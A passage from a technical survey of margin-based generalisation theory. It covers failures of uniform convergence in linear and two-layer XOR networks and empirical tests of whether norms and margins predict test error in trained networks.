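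The flipped classifier also has a third of the largest margin on S, or a fraction (1 − κ)/(1 + κ) of it in general. Any bound of the form G/(margin)ᵖ, where G may depend on n, d and σ, must be close to 1 for the flipped classifier, so it is at least about 1/3ᵖ for the max-margin classifier. That is 33% for p = 1 and 11% for p = 2, while the max-margin classifier's actual test error is 10⁻⁵⁶. If the bound covers all linear classifiers, as classical margin bounds do, the last row of the table raises these minimums to 74% and 56%.

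The main term of the simple margin bound, 2R/(γ√n), is about 2/√(1 + κ) for the max-margin classifier on these data, or 1.6 in our example. It falls below one half only when κ exceeds 15, which requires more than 30,000 examples. The leave-one-out bound applies only to the max-margin classifier, so the flipped classifier does not rule it out. But this bound is about 1/(1 + κ), or 67% in our example, and it is no better than guessing when κ is below 1.

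A penalty on the norm would not remove the memorised part, because for κ < 1 the memorised part gives more margin per unit of norm than the signal does. The example differs from many cases of benign overfitting, where a penalty can prevent memorisation. Here all the labels are correct, and the difficulty comes from having too few examples for the dimension.

### The same effect in a two-layer network

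The nonlinear result uses a version of the noisy 2-XOR problem. Inputs are x = z + ξ, where z is one of μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂ with equal probability, and ξ is noise in the remaining d − 2 dimensions. The label is +1 for ±μ₁ and −1 for ±μ₂. The network averages aᵢφ(wᵢ·x) over its neurons, with fixed output weights aᵢ = ±1, half of each sign, and the activation

φ(z) = max(0, z)ʰ, with 1 < h < 2.

The normalised margin is the margin divided by the h-th power of the root-mean-square length of the neurons.

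Two thresholds determine the behaviour. Uniform convergence fails below κ = 4, and near-max-margin networks generalise above a lower threshold that depends on h. Glasgow and colleagues define the lower threshold by an equation, which simplifies to

κ_gen = 2^(1+2/h) − 4.

It is 3.05 for h = 1.1, 1.04 for h = 1.5 and 0.15 for h = 1.9.

We can see where the formula comes from by comparing two ways to use the neurons with output weight +1, which each have length 1. These neurons have to fit two clusters, around μ₁ and −μ₁, each containing a quarter of the data.

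- Every neuron can memorise both clusters. Its input to the activation is then √(2/κ) on each of their examples, and each example receives (2/κ)^(h/2) on average.
- Half of the neurons can specialise in each cluster, combining the signal with memorised noise. Their input to the activation is √(1 + 4/κ), but only half of them respond to a given example, so it receives ½(1 + 4/κ)^(h/2) on average.

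The second option is better exactly when κ is above κ_gen. A larger h favours specialisation because the activation gives more weight to a few large inputs than to many moderate ones. For an ordinary ReLU, where h = 1, both thresholds equal 4, so there is no range in which uniform convergence fails but near-max-margin networks are known to generalise.

By the theorem, if κ exceeds κ_gen by a fixed amount and d/n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−n/c), every network with at least 1 − ε times the largest margin has test error at most exp(−1/(cσ²)). The constant c does not depend on n, d or σ. If κ is below κ_gen, then for any ε > 0 and large enough d/n, some network has at least 1 − ε times the largest margin but a test error of exactly one half.

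For example, let h = 1.5, n = 1,000, d = 1,000,000 and σ² = 0.0005, so κ = 2. The normalised margin is 0.57 for the specialised network and 0.50 for the memorising network. The memorising network thus reaches 88% of the larger margin but still errs half the time.

The flipped data set now exchanges μ₁ and μ₂ but keeps the noise and the labels. In each specialised neuron, memorised noise contributes 4/κ times as much as the signal, so for κ < 4 a network trained on the flipped set still classifies the original training set correctly. In our example, its margin on the original set is 35% of the largest margin, but it misclassifies nearly all new inputs. The theorem on bounds of the form G/(margin)ᵖ is slightly weaker than in the linear case, because it requires the class to contain all near-max-margin networks with probability at least 3/4.

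The proof is harder than for linear classifiers because a neuron's output is not the sum of the outputs of its signal part and its memorising part. A neuron might also use the signal μ₁ to gain margin on one positive cluster while losing it on the other. Glasgow and colleagues rule this out by reducing the whole network to a problem with three variables: a neuron's signal component and the two amounts it memorises on a pair of examples from opposite clusters.

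### What gradient descent reaches

In the linear problem, one step of gradient descent from zero gets close to the largest margin. The step gives a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, which combines signal and memorised noise in the ideal proportions. In our example, this vector has about 93% of the largest margin, and it falls short only because the noise vectors are not exactly orthogonal.

Even a much smaller margin would guarantee low test error for gradient descent on these data. Gradient descent from zero stays in the span of the training inputs, and no vector in that span can fit the examples without having some signal component. The memorising direction is outside the span. Glasgow and colleagues proved that for vectors in the span, a large average margin guarantees low test error. In our example, a vector in the span whose average margin is half the maximum must have a signal component of about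 0.29, and we calculate a test error far below one in a million. A nearly maximal margin is therefore necessary only if the margin is all we know about the classifier.

For the XOR network, nobody has shown that gradient descent reaches a near-maximal margin, and it may end at a KKT point with a much smaller margin. Glasgow's later proof for stochastic gradient descent on parity data uses at least order d examples, while the results here need d to be several times larger than the number of examples n.

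Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, proved a margin guarantee for gradient descent itself on linearly separable data. They trained the hidden layer of a two-layer leaky ReLU network with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − q), which is zero once an example's margin q reaches 1. Training stops after finitely many steps, and the norm of the weights is then at most of order 1/α times the norm the network would need to reproduce the linear max-margin classifier, where α is the slope of the activation for negative inputs. The network therefore has at least a constant fraction of that classifier's margin.

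In their data, the signal accounts for a share s of the squared length of the inputs, and k of the n training labels are wrong. If d is at least of order n, k at most of order α²n and s at least of order 1/k, the test error is at most exp(−Cα²d/k) for some constant C. Earlier results for such networks, including that of Frei and colleagues, required d to grow at least as fast as n². If s is at most of order α³/d, the test error is at least 1/8.

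A constant fraction of the margin is enough here because the assumptions make κ = ns/(1 − s) large. With correct labels, the memorising direction reaches only 1/√(1 + κ) of the largest linear margin, or 10% for κ = 99, so a classifier with a moderate share of that margin must rely on the signal. This is consistent with the failures at κ = 0.5, where memorising alone reaches 82% of the largest margin.

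The analysis does not extend to XOR data, which are not linearly separable. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Xu and colleagues on benign overfitting for XOR data, but that result requires d to grow at least as fast as n⁵, which is 10¹⁵ dimensions for a thousand examples.

All these models also separate signal from noise cleanly. In Glasgow and colleagues' data, the signal is equally strong in every example. They expect their proofs to extend to other noise distributions with similar concentration, but they expect the generalisation threshold to change if the signal varies substantially.

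### Bounds that avoid the impossibility results

Several replies to the impossibility results rely on the fact that they rule out only particular kinds of bound. The most direct objection to Nagarajan and Kolter is that their classifier has a low test error and a high error on S′, whereas a useful guarantee only has to exclude the reverse. They acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to truly one-sided bounds, but show that it does apply to PAC-Bayesian bounds, which are usually presented as one-sided. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) concludes that only bounds that make full use of zero training error may avoid the impossibility results. The flipped classifier has zero training error, so the later result also covers such bounds if the same class has to be used for both signal directions.

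Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate instead of the learned classifier. They write the learned classifier's gap between test and training error as the sum of the surrogate's own gap, the difference in test error between the two classifiers, and the difference in training error. Only the first term needs uniform convergence.

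They demonstrate this on inputs with an even number of binary coordinates, where the label depends on whether at most half of the coordinates equal 1. The learned classifier errs only on exact opposites of training inputs, so uniform convergence fails for the same reason as before. The surrogate averages over classifiers trained after redrawing the first k coordinates of every training input. With 100 coordinates and 1,000 examples, their formula bounds the expected gap by 1.4% for k = 20 and by about 0.001% for k = 30. The example mainly illustrates the method, because we can see directly that the classifier errs on at most 1,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

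In our linear example, the signal direction μ is a natural surrogate. Replacing the mixture with μ leaves the test error almost unchanged only if the mixture contains enough signal. The near-maximal margin guarantees that it does, so the two approaches are compatible.

Another approach lets the class of predictors depend on the training set. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) bounds the error of all low-norm linear predictors that fit the given sample perfectly, which is enough to explain why the minimum-norm fit succeeds in some regression problems with Gaussian inputs. *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ1-margin classifiers* (2022) uses the same method for classification with the L1 norm. Its proof first bounds the norm of the max-margin classifier, scaled to margin 1, by a number M. It then bounds the error of every classifier with margin at least 1 and norm at most M.

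This method needs a precise value of M. In our example, with the Euclidean norm, the smallest norm at margin 1 is 0.58. If M is 11% larger than this, every classifier in the class has at least 90% of the largest margin and a test error of at most about 0.01%. If M is 23% larger, the class also contains the memorising direction.

*A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) proves a bound for max-margin linear classification in terms of the squared hinge loss. This bound is optimistic, meaning it improves when the training loss is near zero. *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (2023) extends this work to a family of losses that includes all smooth ones. In our example, however, the squared hinge loss is a poor guide to the error rate. The max-margin classifier, scaled to margin 1 on the training set, has y w·x of about 1/3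 on new examples. Its squared hinge loss there is about 0.44, so even an exact bound on this loss would guarantee only that the test error is below about 44%.

None of these approaches yet covers deep networks. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* lists that extension as an open challenge, and *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective essay on Nagarajan and Kolter's work, says that later attempts at one-sided bounds have had little practical success.

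## Measured margins and bounds in trained networks

Measurements on trained networks can show, separately, whether a bound is below 1 and so guarantees anything, whether it is larger for networks that generalise worse, and whether changing the margin changes the test error. Bounds of 50 and 100 for two networks guarantee nothing, but they may still rank the networks correctly. The ranking may also be correct even if the margin itself has no effect on the test error, because the difficulty of the data can influence both.

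Most of the experiments use data with ten classes, where the margin of an example is the output for its correct class minus the largest output for any other class.

### The size of the bounds

Lyu and Li trained a network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs, and its margin ended at about 0.0012 times the product of its layer norms. If we assume that every image has length 1, and ignore the number of classes and the repeated weights in the convolutional layers, the main term of Golowich and colleagues' bound is 23 for the 60,000 training images. The network's test error was 0.9%.

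The bound can grow with more data, because the normalised margin can shrink as the training set grows. In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on MNIST training sets of different sizes n. They used one example per step and stopped once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but two bounds based on spectral norms, including the one by Bartlett and colleagues, grew at least like n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data reduces the test error by a factor of 2.7 and increases the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8.

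The bounds grew with the number of training examples, n, because the weights grew. A bound of order 1/(normalised margin × √n) improves with n only if the normalised margin falls more slowly than 1/√n. In these networks the margin stayed near 10 while the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n, so the normalised margin, which is the ratio of the two, fell like 1/n. Measuring the weights from their initial values did not help, because that distance also grew, at least like n^0.4. No other fixed reference point would have helped either, because two networks trained from the same starting point on different samples ended farther apart as n increased. The bounds scaled better with n when the batches were larger.

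Some bounds below 1 exist, but they rely on other quantities. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) described almost all existing bounds as vacuous on current tasks, but cited as an exception a 2017 bound by Dziugaite and Roy, who optimised it over Gaussian distributions of weights. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, computed a bound from the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. For a ResNet-50 on two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR10, this bound was close to the test error and ranked the data sets correctly by difficulty.

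Zhang and Louis estimate the probability by treating the network as infinitely wide and untrained, which leaves out the optimiser and any feature learning. Their bound is also for a classifier drawn at random from those that fit the data, and this classifier may differ from the trained network.

### Ranking networks by norms and margins

The first measurements, made by Bartlett and colleagues in 2017, were encouraging. They trained AlexNet without normalisation layers or regularisation and plotted the margins of all the training examples. On CIFAR10 the raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but once divided by the spectral complexity, they were clearly larger for true labels. These normalised margins were much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR10, while CIFAR100, which has 100 classes and a high test error, looked about as hard as CIFAR10 with random labels. The product of the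 spectral norms kept growing after the test error had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

These comparisons involve large differences between data sets. Jiang and colleagues warned that randomising labels is an artificial change to the data and can mislead about how a measure behaves in ordinary use. They instead trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR10, with three settings each for depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and optimiser. Training stopped when the average loss reached 0.01. They used Kendall's rank correlation to compare each measure with the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. The correlation is 1 if the measure puts the networks in the same order as the gap does, −1 if it reverses that order, and near 0 if the two are unrelated.

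The table gives some of Jiang and colleagues' results. The path norm is the square root of a sum over all paths from input to output, where each path contributes the product of its squared weights. The sharpness measure is larger when a smaller change to the weights, relative to their size, is enough to damage the fit to the training data. For the margin, they used the tenth percentile over the training set instead of the minimum.

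| Measure | All networks | Only depth differs | Only learning rate differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms / margin | −0.57 | −0.91 | −0.70 |
| Product of Frobenius norms / margin | −0.30 | −0.91 | 0.58 |
| Sum of Frobenius norms / margin | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Path norm / margin | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Sharpness | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Depth explains much of the failure of the product of Frobenius norms, the quantity in Golowich and colleagues' bound. The deeper networks in this collection had smaller generalisation gaps, but each added layer multiplies the product by another norm. When only depth differed, the products of Frobenius norms and of spectral norms both scored −0.91, as did the number of parameters. The measure that uses a sum of Frobenius norms scored 0.88. The product of spectral norms also failed when depth was fixed, so depth is not its only problem.

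The margin contributed almost nothing to these rankings. Without it, the overall correlations for the first four rows would be −0.56, −0.30, 0.42 and 0.37. For the inverse margin alone, Jiang and colleagues report 0.12 in their main text and −0.12 in their appendix, so the sign is unclear. The stopping rule may partly explain why the margin contributed so little, because networks that stop at the same training loss probably have similar unnormalised margins.

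An average correlation can also hide cases where a measure always fails. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) therefore looked at the worst case. It compared pairs of settings that differed in one choice, such as a depth of two layers against three, with ten networks trained per setting on CIFAR10 or SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each of the 24 measures predicted the wrong order every time for at least one pair of settings.

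Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although the product of Frobenius norms sometimes rose with n in shallow, narrow networks. Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed. For depth on CIFAR10, no measure was much better than chance even on average, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found high correlations. The two collections of networks differ in several ways, including the use of dropout, so a measure that does well on one collection may not do well on another. Width was hard to test because it changed the generalisation gap by more than the noise in only 328 of 4,000 comparisons.

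In 2025, Zhang and Louis found a similar sensitivity to the optimiser when they trained a ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 FashionMNIST examples. With stochastic gradient descent, momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error barely differed between the three setups, and dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove the differences in the path norm.

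Zhang and Louis suggest that the optimiser's implicit bias may be responsible. In linear regression, they had found that how a norm of the weights changes with n depends on which norm the chosen solution minimises. This fits the requirement from the background section that all three premises refer to the same norm. A bound that uses the path norm does not meet that requirement for Adam or gradient descent.

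Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which can make the output independent of the scale of the weights. Zhang and Louis proved that, for fully scale-invariant networks, some choices of learning rate and weight decay make the weights grow exponentially while the network computes the same function at every step. A bound that depends on the size of these weights can therefore become arbitrarily large without a change in the test error.

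### Setting the margin directly

Even a reliable ranking would not establish whether a larger margin causes lower test error. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* by setting the normalised margin directly. They scaled all inputs to the same length, rescaled every layer to a fixed Frobenius norm after each step, and trained with a squared loss whose target was α times the label. A network that reaches zero loss then has a normalised margin determined by α.

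One experiment used five-layer networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images. The network with true labels had target α = 1, and the network with random labels had target α = 100. The random-label network had the larger margins even after division by the spectral complexity, the reverse of the order that Bartlett and colleagues had observed. Its test accuracy was 10%, compared with 81% for the true-label network.

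The result is consistent with the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, but it limits how useful their bound can be here. The bound must hold for the random-label network, so it must be at least 0.9 at that network's margins. The true-label network had smaller margins and therefore a larger bound, although its test error was only 19%. The comparison would have been fairer if both networks had been trained towards the largest margin they could reach, since premise 3 concerns the largest margin that the data allow.

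Another experiment compared two networks with similar margins on the same 500 MNIST images. Farhang and colleagues trained both networks on these images with the same target, but one also had to fit 1,000 randomly labelled images. Their test accuracies were 81% and 35%. Any uniform convergence bound on test error computed from the 500 images and their margins must therefore be at least about 0.65 for both networks.

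Farhang and colleagues found that the margin did matter in ordinary training. They trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST images, varying the initial weight scale, the target α, or the normalised margin itself, and larger normalised margins gave higher test accuracy. When they plotted accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of the layer norms, the curves from all three experiments nearly coincided.

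They explain this by modelling very wide networks as random functions. If we pick such a function at random from those that fit the training data with margin γ, its output on a new input is the sum of a part proportional to γ, which depends on the training labels, and a random part of size σᴸ, where σ is the scale of the weights in each of the L layers. A small normalised margin γ/σᴸ therefore means that noise dominates the prediction. Averaging m such functions shrinks the noise by a factor of √m, so averaging 100 of them should help as much as a tenfold larger margin. In an experiment on even and odd digits, averages of many small-margin networks did reach the accuracy of single large-margin ones.

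In this model, a larger margin stops helping once the noise is negligible. This may explain why test accuracy did not improve in Lyu and Li's MNIST run while the normalised margin rose about 21-fold.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) measures how far we can move from a training example in a given direction before the predicted class changes. If the network is nearly linear along the way, this distance is at least about the margin divided by the network's sensitivity in that direction. The paper also checks whether the prediction holds all the way from one training image to another of the same class. For a three-layer network on MNIST, the share of pairs for which it held rose from 39% to 82% over ten epochs, while test accuracy rose from 86.2% to 91.7%. Many quantities change steadily during training, so this correlation alone is weak evidence.

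The study also added a term to the loss, evaluated at randomly perturbed copies of the training images. The table gives test accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Added term | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| Rewards a large margin at the perturbed images | 89.0% | 86.4% |
| Rewards confident mistakes at the perturbed images | 75.2% | 77.9% |

The drop in the last row is unsurprising, because that term directly trains the network to make mistakes close to the data. The gains in the middle row are more informative, but they are small and came with an increase in the average distance of only 4% on MNIST and 2% on FashionMNIST. The intervention changes the margin at perturbed inputs and does not control the norm of the weights, so it does not test the normalised margin. An accuracy of 87% on MNIST, where many methods exceed 98%, suggests that training was far from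 complete.

### Other margins and unfinished training

The rankings may be poor because the smallest output margin is the wrong quantity to measure. Zhang and Louis cite work by Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, who found that the whole distribution of margins predicts the gap better than the minimum does. In the later study, Jiang and colleagues point out that the networks in that work did not differ in depth, that their training errors could differ widely, and that some of the measures had parameters fitted to the networks under comparison. Wei and Ma proved a bound that uses margins at all layers, but their proof does not show that the bound ranks networks better. Lyu and Li's theorem covers only the output margin, so premise 1 would need a new proof for margins in hidden layers.

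Another reply is that practical training stops long before the margin has finished growing. The networks of Jiang and colleagues support this. Their average loss of 0.01 over 50,000 images adds up to 500, whereas Lyu and Li's theorem applies only once the total loss falls below ln 2, or about 0.69. The rankings therefore tested the bounds on networks that had not been trained long enough for the guarantees of margin maximisation theory to apply.

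Bartlett and colleagues, however, observed that the distribution of normalised margins settled during training even though the weights kept growing. This is compatible with a margin that keeps growing, because logarithmic growth can look constant. In Lyu and Li's experiment, the run with a constant step size ended with 15% of the normalised margin reached with growing steps, and therefore at most 15% of the largest that network could achieve. This is far too small for guarantees like those of Glasgow and colleagues, which require a nearly maximal margin.

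For the last layer alone, we could measure exactly how far the margin falls short of the maximum, because finding a max-margin solution is a convex problem when the features are held fixed. In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes checking whether the margin on the last hidden layer's features keeps growing after the network has fitted the data, and whether the output weights align with a max-margin solution.
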